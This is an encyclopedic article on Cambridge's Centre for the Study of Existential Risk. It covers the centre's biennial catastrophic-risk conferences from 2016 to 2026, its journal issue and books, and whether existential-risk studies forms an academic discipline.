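# The Cambridge Conferences on Catastrophic Risk and the attempt to make existential-risk studies an academic field

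## What the Cambridge centre set out to build

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a University of Cambridge research centre whose staff study threats that could end the human species or bring down civilisation. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set it up in 2012. By its own account, CSER hired its first postdoctoral researchers in September 2015 and grew to a full-time team of fourteen. They work on biological risks, environmental risks, artificial intelligence and the management of extreme technological risk in general. Since 2023 the centre has been part of the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity.

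The founders wanted to do more than publish research papers. When the University of Cambridge announced the centre in 2012, they spoke of giving these issues "prominence and academic respectability" and of bringing together people from several disciplines. In 2021 the university submitted an account of the centre's work, titled *Existential Risk: Building a Field and Influencing Policy*, to the Research Excellence Framework, the periodic national assessment of British university research. Since 2016 the centre's staff have held a conference every two years. They have also edited a journal issue and two books and started graduate degrees. How far this amounts to an academic field depends on what one thinks was missing before and how one defines a field.

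### Why the founders thought universities had neglected the subject

Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023) edited *The Era of Global Risk* for the centre's tenth anniversary. In the preface, Rees writes that extreme threats had until recently received minimal attention, far less than routine accidents, and that universities still give them too low a priority. Rees's explanation is partly political. A minister has little reason to spend money on a disaster that will probably not arrive before the next election and that would strike the whole world, not just the minister's voters. Rees gives no count of researchers or grants, so the comparison with routine accidents rests on Rees's judgment as a well-placed observer.

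Electoral incentives do not explain much about universities, though, where scholars spend whole careers on subjects that voters don't ask about. In 1969 the social psychologist Donald Campbell offered an account of how academics choose their topics, which Jacobs (2013) recounts in *In Defense of Disciplines*. Campbell blamed "the ethnocentrism of disciplines", by which he meant that members of a department or scholarly association behave rather like a tribe and favour their own. Important social topics that lie outside every group's central concerns then get little or no attention.

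A study of volcanoes in CSER's other book, *An Anthology of Global Risk* (edited by Beard and Hobson, 2024), illustrates what can fall into such a gap. Lara Mani, Asaf Tzachor and Paul Cole mapped active volcanoes alongside the places where the world's manufacturing and transport are concentrated. They concluded that even a fairly weak eruption in the wrong place could do harm on a global scale. A volcanologist who ranks eruptions by explosive force would have no reason to single out those volcanoes, and an economist who studies shipping would not ordinarily look at volcanoes.

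Catastrophic risks are also hard to study. In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, the introduction to the journal issue that followed the first Cambridge conference, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh point out that the worst disasters are very rare or have never happened. Researchers therefore have little data and few past cases to learn from. A scholar whose training and promotion depend on testing hypotheses against many observations has an obvious reason to work on something else.

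Many scientists were already studying particular dangers. They had worried publicly about nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and climate change and pandemics had large research communities. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledge this, and they count these specialists, along with experts on disaster response and risk analysis, as a vital resource. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which opened in 2005, had also treated extreme risks as a class before CSER did. The narrower complaint that remains is that very few people compared the dangers, looked at how they might combine, or asked which of them could go beyond great harm and end humanity. One could respond by founding a new discipline or simply by getting the existing specialists to talk to each other.

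### Existential risk and global catastrophic risk

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Oxford institute. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) defined it as a risk that "threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or that would drastically and permanently ruin that life's potential to develop in desirable ways. CSER's researchers have used a very similar definition. In the Templeton World Charity Foundation's interview *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, then the centre's executive director, described a threat that might wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its potential to flourish, and gave the example of an asteroid impact like the one that killed off the dinosaurs. Researchers dispute the exact definition, particularly the word "potential".

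Global catastrophic risk is the wider category, covering any risk of serious harm on a planetary scale. It includes disasters from which humanity could recover, such as a pandemic as deadly as the Black Death. Researchers disagree about how much harm is enough. In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues put the threshold at the deaths of about a tenth of the world's population, or a comparable impact. Beard and colleagues note that other authors have preferred a quarter of the population, and that one chapter of their own book uses a million deaths. With eight billion people alive, the highest threshold is two billion deaths, two thousand times the lowest, so researchers who use the same term may have very different events in mind.

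Suppose a new disease kills 800 million people, the middle figure. Nobody now living has experienced anything like that, as Rhodes, Baum and colleagues (2016) observed in *Resetting the frame*, but earlier generations may have. According to a 2016 article in HuffPost, the Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian may each have killed closer to one in six of the people then alive, while the influenza of 1918 killed at most one in twenty, which is below the threshold. If the survivors of the new disease kept their farms, power stations, schools and governments running, and their number grew by one per cent a year, the world's population would recover in about eleven years. The loss would be appalling, but it would be a global catastrophe and not an existential one, because later generations could still do nearly everything they might have done without it.

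If the same number of people died but governments fell, trade stopped, skills died with the people who had them, and industrial society never returned, the result would be what Bostrom calls "unrecovered collapse". He classes it as an existential catastrophe, even though most of humanity survives the initial disaster. The classification depends on whether recovery remains possible, not on the number of dead, and Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh draw the line in the same place. This makes existential risks hard to identify in advance, because a forecast has to cover whether the survivors could recover as well as how many people a war or a disease would kill. Bostrom grants that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse must explain why the survivors would not rebuild.

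To show why the distinction matters so much, Bostrom quotes a thought experiment that the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because killing the last 1% would also prevent all the history that might have followed. He argued that civilisation is only a few thousand years old and that the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion.

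That line of thought leads to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a leading moral priority because most people who will ever live may live then. Longtermists have a special reason to rank extinction above other disasters, since it would prevent all those future lives as well as end present ones.

Longtermism has many adherents within effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Beard and Hobson describe the movement as a substantial source of money and researchers for work on existential risk. People can want to prevent human extinction without holding either set of views, because extinction would kill everyone now alive.

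### What makes a discipline more than a topic

A field is a group of researchers, whatever their training, who work on a common topic and read one another's work. A discipline is a field that has its own concepts, methods, degrees and posts, and can train its own successors. In an encyclopedia article on the idea of a discipline, the information scientist Björn Hammarfelt distinguishes the two mainly by organisation, since a discipline has departments, conferences and a labour market, while a field can span departments and include people outside universities.

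*What Are Academic Disciplines?* (Krishnan, 2009), a working paper for Britain's National Centre for Research Methods, provides a fuller test. It lists six characteristics of a discipline, and older subjects that border on existential risk illustrate most of them.

A discipline has an object of study, which it may share with other disciplines. Disaster studies examines the harm that events such as earthquakes and floods do to human societies, while geologists study the same earthquakes as movements of rock. A discipline also builds up specialist knowledge about its object. According to Beard and Hobson's summary, decades of disaster research have shown that earthquakes seldom kill people on their own, and that most victims die because buildings fall on them.

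Krishnan's next requirement is a set of theories and concepts that organise such knowledge. Disaster researchers distinguish the hazard, which is the damaging event, from vulnerability, the weakness that lets it do harm, and exposure, the contact between the two. In the earthquake example, the hazard is the shaking, the vulnerability is a building that cannot withstand it, and the exposure comes from putting the building and the people where earthquakes happen. These terms also provide the technical terminology that Krishnan lists as a separate requirement. In ordinary speech "hazard" and "risk" mean much the same thing, but to a disaster researcher a violent earthquake under an empty desert is a severe hazard that carries hardly any risk.

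Methods are fifth on the list, and futures studies, the systematic study of possible futures, is the more useful case here. Its practitioners use the Delphi technique, in which experts answer a set of questions separately, see a summary of the whole panel's answers and then revise their own over several rounds. They also use horizon scanning, in which groups of experts search systematically for emerging threats and opportunities. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend both to existential-risk researchers as tools from related fields. Borrowing methods is sensible, but a subject that borrows all of them has a weaker claim to be a separate discipline on Krishnan's test.

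The last characteristic, which Krishnan considers perhaps the most crucial, is a set of institutions: taught subjects, departments and professional associations. Library and information science acquired them over time. According to Hammarfelt, it began as a mixture of literary studies, psychology, sociology, management, computer science and other subjects, and then developed towards a discipline in its own right. Krishnan gives institutions such weight because a discipline can reproduce itself from one generation to the next only through them, which is why the founders of a new one usually start by creating a professorial chair. The sociologist Stephen Turner, whom Hammarfelt quotes, defines a discipline by that cycle. People with a degree in the subject hold posts that let them award the same degree to others, and graduates of one university go on to study or teach the subject at another.

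Scholars do not agree on how much of this a subject needs. For Krishnan, the more of the six characteristics a subject has, the more likely it is to count as a discipline. English literature counts as one although it has no unifying theory or method and no stable object. Jacobs is stricter and reserves the word for subjects with degree-granting departments at a large number of universities, a standard that even astronomy may not meet. Hammarfelt objects that it is unclear where the cut-off lies, and that a shrinking subject such as classics would at some point stop being a discipline merely because universities had closed departments. A young subject with a single centre, its own degree and a few permanent posts could have many of Krishnan's characteristics and still fall far short of Jacobs's standard.

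The Cambridge researchers called their subject existential-risk studies. Krishnan remarks that subjects with "studies" in the title mostly date from after the Second World War and tend to lack theory or specific methods, which lowers their standing. But he adds that this lack can be deliberate. Scholars in women's studies in the 1970s wanted it to remain "undisciplined", while those in other such subjects set about acquiring theories, methods and departments.

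People who work on existential risk have divided over a similar choice, and three views of what the subject should become appear in their writings. The first is that it should be a separate discipline with its own concepts, methods, degrees and posts. The second is that it should be a meeting place for existing disciplines, where volcanologists, lawyers, engineers and philosophers apply their own training to a shared problem. The third, which owes most to Bostrom, is that the value of the long-term future should guide the research, so that scholars choose their questions by how much the answers would help to protect that future.

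## The six conferences, 2016 to 2026

CSER has held six conferences since 2016, and each time its staff have had to choose whether to divide the programme by hazard or by common problems, such as how to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. The choice is also, at least in practice, a decision about what kind of subject existential risk is. Dividing by hazard lets specialists in climate or biology spend a day with people who share their training, while dividing by problem relies on a climate scientist and a biologist having enough to say to each other. CSER says the series is meant to address the research community's own problems and to maintain its links with "other communities that contribute to the field". The balance between these two aims changed from one meeting to the next, as did the rules on who could attend.

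### The Oxford conference of 2008

Cambridge had a precedent in the conference on global catastrophic risks that the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre, held at Oxford's Saïd Business School from 17 to 20 July 2008. The institute called the area neglected and hoped to increase academic interest in it and to create a forum for "the common problems and methodologies" that affect the study of such risks. In the same year Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published a book of essays, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, with a foreword by Rees.

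In the programme of the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*, the organisers grouped the lectures mainly by the source of the danger. "Hostile acts" covered nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, and "nature" included comets, asteroids and the 1918 influenza. "Unintended consequences" included climate change, artificial intelligence and molecular manufacturing, the idea of building products molecule by molecule. Lectures under "contexts" covered subjects relevant across the different dangers, such as insurance, social collapse and the biases that distort how people think about the end of the world. Rafaela Hillerbrand, Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg contributed a lecture on the methodological problems of low-probability, high-stakes risks.

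On 21 July, the day after the conference closed, the institute and Oxford's Policy Foresight Programme ran a workshop for academics and policymakers. They asked what the biggest threats to civilisation were and how to reduce or prepare for them, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks report published* (2008). So Oxford had already tried most of what CSER would later do, including mixing disciplines, looking for shared methods and trying to reach government. CSER's main addition was to hold a conference every two years.

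### One hazard a day in 2016

CSER held its first conference at Clare College, Cambridge, from 12 to 14 December 2016. PreventionWeb, a United Nations website about disaster risk, lists the full title as "Managing Emerging Risks – Where Next?" The organisers gave one day each to machine intelligence, the environment (biodiversity loss and climate change) and bioengineering.

The organisers set the same three themes for every day so that the event would not turn into three separate conferences. Speakers were to cover the current understanding of the risks and how to mitigate them, the history of attempts to deal with them in universities, industry and government, and the directions that work should take next. Keynote speakers would then draw lessons from the whole range of technological risks. The plan makes most sense if the three subjects were at different stages, as the titles of the days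 suggest. The day on machine intelligence was called "Creating a Community for Beneficial AI", whereas the bioengineering day was about "lessons from recent cases". Biologists had already spent years arguing over "dual-use" research, which can serve both good and harmful purposes, and Jo Husbands of the United States National Academies spoke about what biologists had learned from those efforts. Researchers worried about artificial intelligence could have learned a good deal from her talk.

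CSER described its aim in two slightly different ways. On its web page for the meeting, *CCCR 2016*, it borrowed Tallinn's phrase "xrisk ecosystem" for a single "thriving community of researchers and others" that it wanted to bring together. In a notice carried by Cambridge Global Food Security, another research centre at the university, it described several distinct communities, among them technologists, security researchers and governance specialists, that still had much to learn from one another. The notice's wording fits the programme better, because the organisers gave ecologists and computer scientists separate days, which they would have had less reason to do if the two groups had already formed one community.

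Most of the main speakers were invited, but CRASSH, the Cambridge humanities research centre that handled enquiries for the event, also published a call for papers. Graduate students and early- and mid-career researchers could submit abstracts of at least 500 words, and those selected by the organisers would speak in interdisciplinary sessions on the second day. The stated aim was to "grow the community engaging with catastrophic and existential risks". The call asked for abstracts on the three chosen areas, none of which obviously covered nuclear war or volcanic eruptions. Someone who wanted to compare risks, or to study how one disaster sets off another, would have had to present the work under one of those areas.

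The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for the meeting through a CSER research programme called Managing Extreme Technological Risk. The Hauser-Raspe Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on dangers from powerful technologies, gave additional support. Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute sat on the six-member organising committee and gave a keynote on AI safety. Sponsors are often involved in academic conferences in this way, but her role shows how much the first meeting depended on a network that already existed outside the university.

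### Invitation only, 2018 and 2020

For the second conference, at Jesus College on 17 and 18 April 2018, CSER dropped the division by hazard. The theme was "Challenges of Existential Risk Research", and the organisers split it into four difficulties that arise whatever the hazard: evaluation and impact, evidence, scope and focus, and communication. Evaluation is difficult because if someone works for ten years to prevent a catastrophe and it doesn't happen, it probably would not have happened anyway, so nobody can easily tell whether the work made a difference.

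Under the new plan, CSER mixed participants from inside and outside the existing research communities. *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk (CCCR) 2018* (2018), published by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna, explains that many of the challenges were not unique to existential risk, so other fields might already have dealt with them. The guests included IIASA's Stefan Hochrainer-Stigler, who works on risk and resilience, because CSER wanted that expertise for the discussion of evaluation and impact assessment. The talks also covered a range of fields. Tamsin Edwards spoke on Antarctic ice and sea levels, Silja Vöneky on how public international law evaluates existential risks, and Seth Baum on making the most of limited evidence. Karin Kuhlemann contrasted "sexy" catastrophic risks with neglected, slow-moving ones.

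IIASA also stated the meeting's purpose most directly, saying that the "final goal" was to explore how to establish "a new interdisciplinary sub-field" that could tackle extreme technological risks systematically. CSER's *CCCR 2018* mentioned only building on recommendations from 2016 and developing the community. IIASA was describing someone else's conference a few days before it began, so its description is limited evidence of the conference's purpose. If the description is accurate, the goal was fairly modest, since a sub-field belongs to a larger field and doesn't need its own departments.

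About eighty people received invitations. One was a visual artist who paints on themes of existential risk, so the guest list evidently extended beyond academic specialists. The artist described the meeting in a blog post, *Outside Jesus College, Cambridge, April 2018* (2018). Speakers filled the mornings, and each afternoon the participants chose between two workshops so that everyone could have a say on the four challenges. The artist found the discussion "deep, analytical, open, inquisitive and creative" and saw a clear effort to involve many disciplines, though this is a delighted guest's impression and not an evaluation. Templeton again provided the main grant, and the Hauser-Raspe Foundation helped pay for the workshops.

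The third conference was due to take place on 6 and 7 April 2020. In a report drafted that February and amended as COVID-19 spread, CSER (2020) listed it as postponed. The organisers held it online from 16 to 19 November. Although people abroad no longer had to fly to Cambridge to attend, the conference remained invitation-only. In *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2020*, CSER explained that it was limiting numbers to keep the event suitable for discussion and networking.

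CSER called the meeting "2020 Hindsight: Our Final Century Revisited", after the book that Rees had published in 2003. Rees gave the keynote, and the organisers used themes from the book to look back at how research on global catastrophic risk had grown since. There were seven sessions:

- what researchers can learn from the history of global catastrophic risk before 2000
- how to assess the chances of a global catastrophe
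- the long-term view of humanity
- global justice
- natural disasters
- the governance of science, including whether it matters who does the research
- environmental collapse

The session on the chances of catastrophe took up the book's best-known claim, that humanity has a 50/50 chance of reaching 2100 without a truly global catastrophe. The organisers noted in the session description, CSER's *50/50*, that many other scholars had made similar predictions, with no sign of agreement. They asked whether researchers should produce such numbers at all and, if so, how. The methods ranged from subjective estimates to the doomsday argument, which infers how long humanity will last from our position in the sequence of all human births. CSER's own staff had already criticised current practice. Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods in a 2019 paper and concluded, according to CSER's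 report, that people in the existential-risk community still often relied on figures from badly applied methods when better ones existed. Returning to Rees's estimate therefore paid tribute to a founder but also exposed a weakness in how the field had presented itself to the public.

The session on natural disasters had a related purpose. Humanity has always lived with asteroids, huge volcanic eruptions and solar flares, and CSER's *CCCR 2020* (2020) treats these as a baseline for assessing other risks. Templeton funded the meeting through a new project, A Science of Global Risk, which also shaped the next conference.

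### A wider door in 2022

CSER returned to Jesus College from 19 to 21 April 2022. The first day was about future risks and how to study them, the second about real catastrophes and what they can teach, and the third about global solutions. The centre used the meeting to present the methods and findings of A Science of Global Risk, a project still funded by its Templeton grant. The conference programme (CSER 2022) described the project as an attempt to develop a systematic way to identify, manage and mitigate extreme risks of every kind. CSER's staff put forward the "hypothesis" that protecting humanity's long-term future requires a science of global risk that is rigorous, creative, open to diverse groups and able to produce concrete proposals. This reads more like a specification for good research than a claim that evidence could contradict. The methods were definite enough, though, and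 included horizon scanning, modelling and writing policy jointly with officials.

Participants could try some of these methods themselves. Each day a CSER researcher gave a morning talk and led an afternoon workshop on the same subject. Luke Kemp spoke on foreseeing the end of the world, then had a group use CSER's earlier horizon scans to map future biological catastrophes. Lara Mani covered communication, using scenario exercises, and Clarissa Rios Rojas covered policy. The keynote speakers all came from outside the centre and included a Swedish marine colonel who studies long-term trends for the British Ministry of Defence, a veteran of AIDS campaigning, a journalist from Vox and the former British politician Oliver Letwin.

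The day on real catastrophes responded to the lack of data that Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh had described after the first conference. A panel discussed the Fukushima nuclear accident, AIDS and COVID-19, all of which do offer data. None of them killed close to a tenth of the world's population. They can show how governments and the public behave under pressure, but it is much less certain that either would behave the same way in a disaster a hundred times larger.

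CSER also made the meeting easier to join. An announcement on an effective altruism forum, *Free to attend*, offered anyone free online access to the panels, lectures and short talks, with discussion on the chat platform Discord, so people elsewhere no longer needed an invitation to listen. There was also a call for papers, according to the events listing PhilEvents. The programme had twenty-four "lightning talks" of seven minutes each, on subjects that included food production after the sun is blocked out, the command of nuclear weapons, and whether a law against ecocide could prevent ecological collapse. These gave the wider community a place on the programme, but CSER's staff and guests still had most of it. The lightning talks lasted less than three hours in total, in a three-day conference, and on both afternoons they started at the same time as a workshop.

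### Submissions and outside chairs in 2024

That changed at the fifth conference, which CSER held in central Cambridge on 17 and 18 September 2024, with optional workshops and a reception the evening before. The organisers invited submissions for the main sessions from students, researchers, practitioners and policymakers in any discipline. Participants paid a registration fee, and the tickets sold out. On its conference page, CSER said the aim was "to break silos between different communities" and to share ways of studying, governing and preventing global catastrophic risks.

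The organisers built the programme around five questions and gave a reason for each. They included systemic risk, the danger that a failure in one place spreads through connected systems, because few researchers had yet linked it to global catastrophe. The weak but badly placed volcanic eruption that Mani, Tzachor and Cole had worried about is an example, and it would not have fitted well into the hazard days of 2016. The organisers included a session on emerging and understudied dangers to counter the impression that researchers in the field cared about only a handful of hazards. They suggested antimicrobial resistance and pollution as "slow-moving disasters" that deserved more attention. They planned a session on disaster response and resilience because national and international planners often leave out global catastrophes. They wanted speakers in the session on intergovernmental institutions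 to consider how those bodies can create catastrophic risk as well as reduce it.

The remaining session was about history. CSER complained that researchers had mostly used "big history", which covers extremely long periods, and had neglected closer studies of particular disasters and of the movements and research fields that their own subject grew out of. The speakers included a historian of early twentieth-century urban catastrophe and a researcher who asked what an African perspective would add to the study of existential risk.

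The move away from hazards had support in the centre's research. Beard and Phil Torres argued for it in a 2020 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, which CSER also summarised. They found that most of the quantitative risk assessments they analysed concentrated on the hazard, and they recommended borrowing the fuller approach of disaster studies, which also covers vulnerability and exposure. They also complained that the research had made too little progress towards a unified method. If they are right, a conference with a separate day for each hazard helps to preserve the problem, because a question such as "what would make a society unable to recover?" comes up every day but is never the main subject.

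The programme for CSER's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2024* (2024) lists two chairs for each session, one from CSER and one from elsewhere. Mani chaired the session on response and resilience with Jenty Kirsch-Wood of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, who had been a keynote speaker in 2022. Her return in a larger role is a small sign that the centre was keeping some of its outside contacts. The outside chair for the session on intergovernmental governance came from the African Union's development agency. Each session had five talks, and only two of the twenty-five were by speakers listed under CSER. About thirty other contributors presented posters.

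The second afternoon also included a panel called "A Recent History of the Field", with Matthew Connelly, CSER's director; Catherine Rhodes, who had helped to organise the first conference; and Sandberg, who had been on the Oxford programme sixteen years earlier.

### Governance in 2026

CSER announced its sixth conference for 17 and 18 September 2026 at Magdalene College. The University of Cambridge sold places at £120, or £60 for students, with an optional formal dinner on the first night. The organisers said they would focus on "the governance challenges shaping tomorrow's world", with longer sessions on climate breakdown, technology and AI, and threats to health security.

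In the spring C2D3, a Cambridge centre for data science, circulated the call for posters, which had four themes: governing catastrophic climate risk, AI and emerging technologies, geopolitics and nuclear weapons, and pandemic preparedness. A fifth category was open to anything else on existential or catastrophic risk. The call returned to the hazard headings CSER had first used ten years earlier, with nuclear weapons added, but governance now gave them a common question, much as the three repeated themes had been meant to do in 2016. The return may have had practical reasons, since governments deal with climate, weapons and disease through separate ministries and treaties, and a negotiator who works on one of these may not see what a session on "systemic risk" has to offer.

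Anyone whose poster the organisers accepted could also give a five-minute talk. This looks closer to the 2022 arrangement than the 2024 one, when submitted papers filled the main sessions. CSER expected participants to pay their own way but offered a limited number of need-based bursaries for tickets, travel or accommodation. The fees were low for an academic conference. For someone coming from another continent, the flight and hotel would cost far more than the ticket, so the bursaries probably mattered more than the student discount.

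### Recordings, programmes and papers

The Oxford organisers left a fairly full record of their conference. By May 2009 the Future of Humanity Institute had posted videos, photographs, press coverage and a report on an informal survey about catastrophic risks that it ran during the meeting. CSER's record is less even. For 2016 there are videos of several keynotes and of talks on biological risk, AI and species extinction. For 2018 CSER published eleven talks, and Beard and Rhodes, both on the centre's staff, wrote a conference report. They judged that the meeting had let the centre work on practical difficulties and identify what it was doing well.

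The 2020 meeting was the easiest to preserve because it was online. CSER released the presentations and discussions, and commissioned several artists to draw cartoons of the sessions, which it collected in *Cartoons from our 2020 conference* (2020). For 2022 and 2024, the fullest documents are the programmes. They are good evidence of who spoke and on what, but not of whether, for example, a historian and a disaster planner who shared a session in 2024 learned anything from each other. The public record of the 2026 conference consists mainly of CSER's advance announcements.

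The first conference also led to published research, including a journal issue. Peter Kareiva, an environmental scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, spoke in 2016 about avoiding species extinction and later wrote a paper with Valerie Carranza on whether ecosystem collapse could threaten humanity's existence. CSER lists it with the conference, along with peer-reviewed papers on supervolcanoes, chemical weapons and the representation of future generations in British policymaking, although none of those three subjects had its own day at Clare College.

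## The journal issue and the edited books

CSER's staff have edited three collections that could give the field the shared literature it needs: a special issue of the journal *Futures* in 2018, an introductory book in 2023 and an anthology of research in 2024. The *Futures* issue included Kareiva and Carranza's paper on ecosystem collapse.

### The special issue of *Futures*

"The Future of Research on Catastrophic and Existential Risk" came out in July 2018. CSER names the philosopher Adrian Currie as its editor, and Currie wrote the introduction with Ó hÉigeartaigh. The issue has fourteen other papers, many of which their authors had first presented at the 2016 conference. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped the issue would show the range of existing work and help the research community grow. They included authors at different career stages and some from outside universities.

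*Futures* had already published special issues on human extinction in 2009 and on catastrophic threats in 2015. The 2015 issue had eleven articles and concentrated on practical ways to reduce the threats, according to *Confronting Future Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research organisation founded in 2011. Currie was therefore adding to a small literature, and had the advantage of a conference that had just brought ecologists, biologists and computer scientists to the same college.

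In *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse* (2018), Kareiva and Carranza asked which kinds of environmental damage could end civilisation. They began by looking at the highest-grossing films of each year from 1956 to 2016, and found ten about environmental collapse. In four of these, including *Erin Brockovich*, a company pollutes or cuts corners for profit, and in the other six a short-sighted society gradually ruins the planet. Kareiva and Carranza worried most about disasters caused by something ecologists had failed to understand, and none of the ten films showed one.

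Kareiva and Carranza then went through the "planetary boundaries", limits that Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed in 2009 for changes such as species loss and fertiliser pollution. On that theory, crossing one of them could be disastrous for humanity. Kareiva and Carranza thought six were unlikely to be existential risks: nitrogen, phosphorus, land use, chemical pollution, particles in the air and the loss of biodiversity. They expected most conservation scientists to flinch at the inclusion of biodiversity. They included it because the number of species in any one place often stays about the same, as newcomers replace those that disappear. Even if half the world's species died out, they could not see how that would bring civilisation down. They also set aside damage to the ozone layer, which an international treaty is reversing.

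That left climate change, the supply of fresh water and the acidification of the oceans. They argued that these problems are different because their effects are delayed and can feed back on themselves. The London fog of 1952 killed 12,000 people, and Britain quickly brought in pollution controls. Rising carbon dioxide gives no such immediate warning, and the warming it causes can release more carbon dioxide from soils and forests, which causes more warming. Separate problems can also combine. Large dams in the United States are ageing, and their engineers designed them for rainfall patterns that no longer hold. In 2017 an exceptionally wet winter in California nearly destroyed the Oroville Dam, and about 190,000 people had to leave their homes.

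The mechanism is convincing, but the examples are far smaller in scale than the conclusion. Kareiva and Carranza also used "existential" more loosely than Bostrom does, for anything that ends civilisation as we know it "either regionally or globally". A drought that destroyed one culture in the twelfth century therefore counts under their definition but not under Bostrom's. *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk*, a post on an effective altruism forum, takes the opposite view and argues that so extreme a loss of species could only follow some worse disaster, such as a war. The disagreement is partly about which definition to use, and an editor who wants a common literature has some reason to settle that.

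Two other contributors wrote about how experts deal with the people who have to act on their advice. Jo Husbands returned to dual-use research in biology, her subject at the 2016 conference. She preferred to make concern about misuse part of "responsible science", so that biologists would think about it as routinely as about plagiarism, rather than control the research by law or treat its misuse as none of a scientist's business. This approach is useful because researchers usually understand a risky experiment sooner than regulators do, but it would do little to stop someone who meant to cause harm.

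Claire Craig had co-written the 2014 annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser, which included a chapter on existential risk. For *Futures* she described how the government handles advice on extreme risks, using its response to the Fukushima nuclear accident as an example. She wrote that politicians fear failing to act when they should have, while scientists are more afraid of reporting a finding that turns out not to be robust. This difference matters a lot for very rare disasters, because a scientist may still be waiting for better data when a minister most needs a warning.

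Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan reported the most tangible result. They surveyed how various countries represent the interests of future generations in government and considered which approaches might suit Britain. They recommended an all-party parliamentary group, an informal body of members from different parties, and launched one in January 2018, before the complete issue came out. Such a group can't pass laws or compel ministers to act, but it can make politicians aware of a subject. Jones and her colleagues considered this an essential first step because future generations hardly featured in British political debate. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped the group would lead to something more permanent.

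John Halstead's paper asked whether research on stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, would make an existential catastrophe more or less likely. Warming of more than 6°C would take humanity far outside anything it has experienced, so a way of cooling the planet might be valuable, but the technology could also create new dangers. Halstead described this as a case of "complex cluelessness", the philosopher Hilary Greaves's term for situations in which there are plausible arguments on each side and no clear way to weigh them. That conclusion does not help a government decide whether to fund the research.

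The remaining papers cover subjects as varied as climate resilience in Korean cities, the criminal prosecution of people blamed for disasters, and the use of neuroscience to develop new chemical weapons. Shahar Avin and colleagues at CSER offered a way to connect such material. They classified catastrophes by the critical systems that fail, the way the harm spreads and the weaknesses in efforts to contain it, rather than by the hazard that starts them. A large volcanic eruption and a nuclear war would have much in common under this scheme, because either could block sunlight and ruin harvests across the world. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas likewise wanted researchers to look beyond spectacular hazards.

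Currie also included a criticism of the field's priorities. Christine Aicardi and colleagues, writing about the Human Brain Project, a European research programme, called speculation about general artificial intelligence "somewhat premature" and thought it distracted people from the more limited systems already spreading. AI has advanced so much since 2018 that it is hard to call such speculation premature now, but the worry about neglecting existing systems doesn't depend on that claim.

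None of the later Cambridge conferences seems to have produced a journal issue of its own. Catherine Rhodes of CSER and the mathematician Olle Häggström co-edited a special issue of *Foresight*, but according to the *Guest editorial* its ten papers grew out of a separate research programme that Häggström had helped to organise in Gothenburg. CSER's list of the issue's contents includes Karin Kuhlemann's paper on "sexy and unsexy" catastrophic risks, which she had also spoken about at the second Cambridge conference in 2018.

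### An introduction for general readers

*The Era of Global Risk: An Introduction to Existential Risk Studies*, published in August 2023, was CSER's attempt to reach people who don't read *Futures*. It is written for educated readers without specialist training, and the electronic edition is free. CSER's *New Book* (2023) announced it as a volume of specially written essays by experts at the centre or collaborating with it. Catherine Richards and Clarissa Rios Rojas, both then researchers at the centre, edited it with Beard and Rees.

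Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023) explain in *Introduction* that many of the chapters grew out of panels at the 2020 online conference. Five of the seven sessions have recognisable counterparts in the book, but the sessions on the chances of a catastrophe and on the long-term view of humanity do not. The editors say they will pay little attention to why anyone should focus on extreme risks. They assume that most people would want protection from such dangers if they had the choice. This lets them write for readers who reject longtermism, but a newcomer could finish the book without learning why Parfit thought the death of the last 1% of people mattered so much.

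The editors put five general chapters first and then five on particular sources of risk. The opening chapter, *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023), tells the story of people who tried to prevent catastrophes. It is organised around the Doomsday Clock, which shows the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' estimate of how close humanity is to destroying itself. The clock stood at three minutes to midnight in 1949, after the first Soviet nuclear test, and at seventeen minutes in 1991, after the Cold War.

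Beard and Bronson believe that policy has made the world safer. President Kennedy predicted that 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the end of the 1970s, yet only ten have ever built them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. This is encouraging, though Kennedy's guess may have been too high, and fewer states may have wanted the weapons in the first place. Bronson was president of the *Bulletin* when the book came out, so its account of the *Bulletin*'s achievements is partly an insider's.

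The other general chapters are mostly attempts to widen the subject. Lalitha Sundaram argues, much as Husbands had five years earlier, that education, professional bodies and laboratory culture, like laws, can make science safer. Sabin Roman reviews models of how societies collapse and finds that an outside shock seldom explains a collapse on its own, since inequality or some other internal weakness has usually made the society vulnerable. Sheri Wells-Jensen and Beard argue that disabled people should have a larger part in the research, because people who must constantly adapt to surroundings designed for others know a great deal about vulnerability and resilience.

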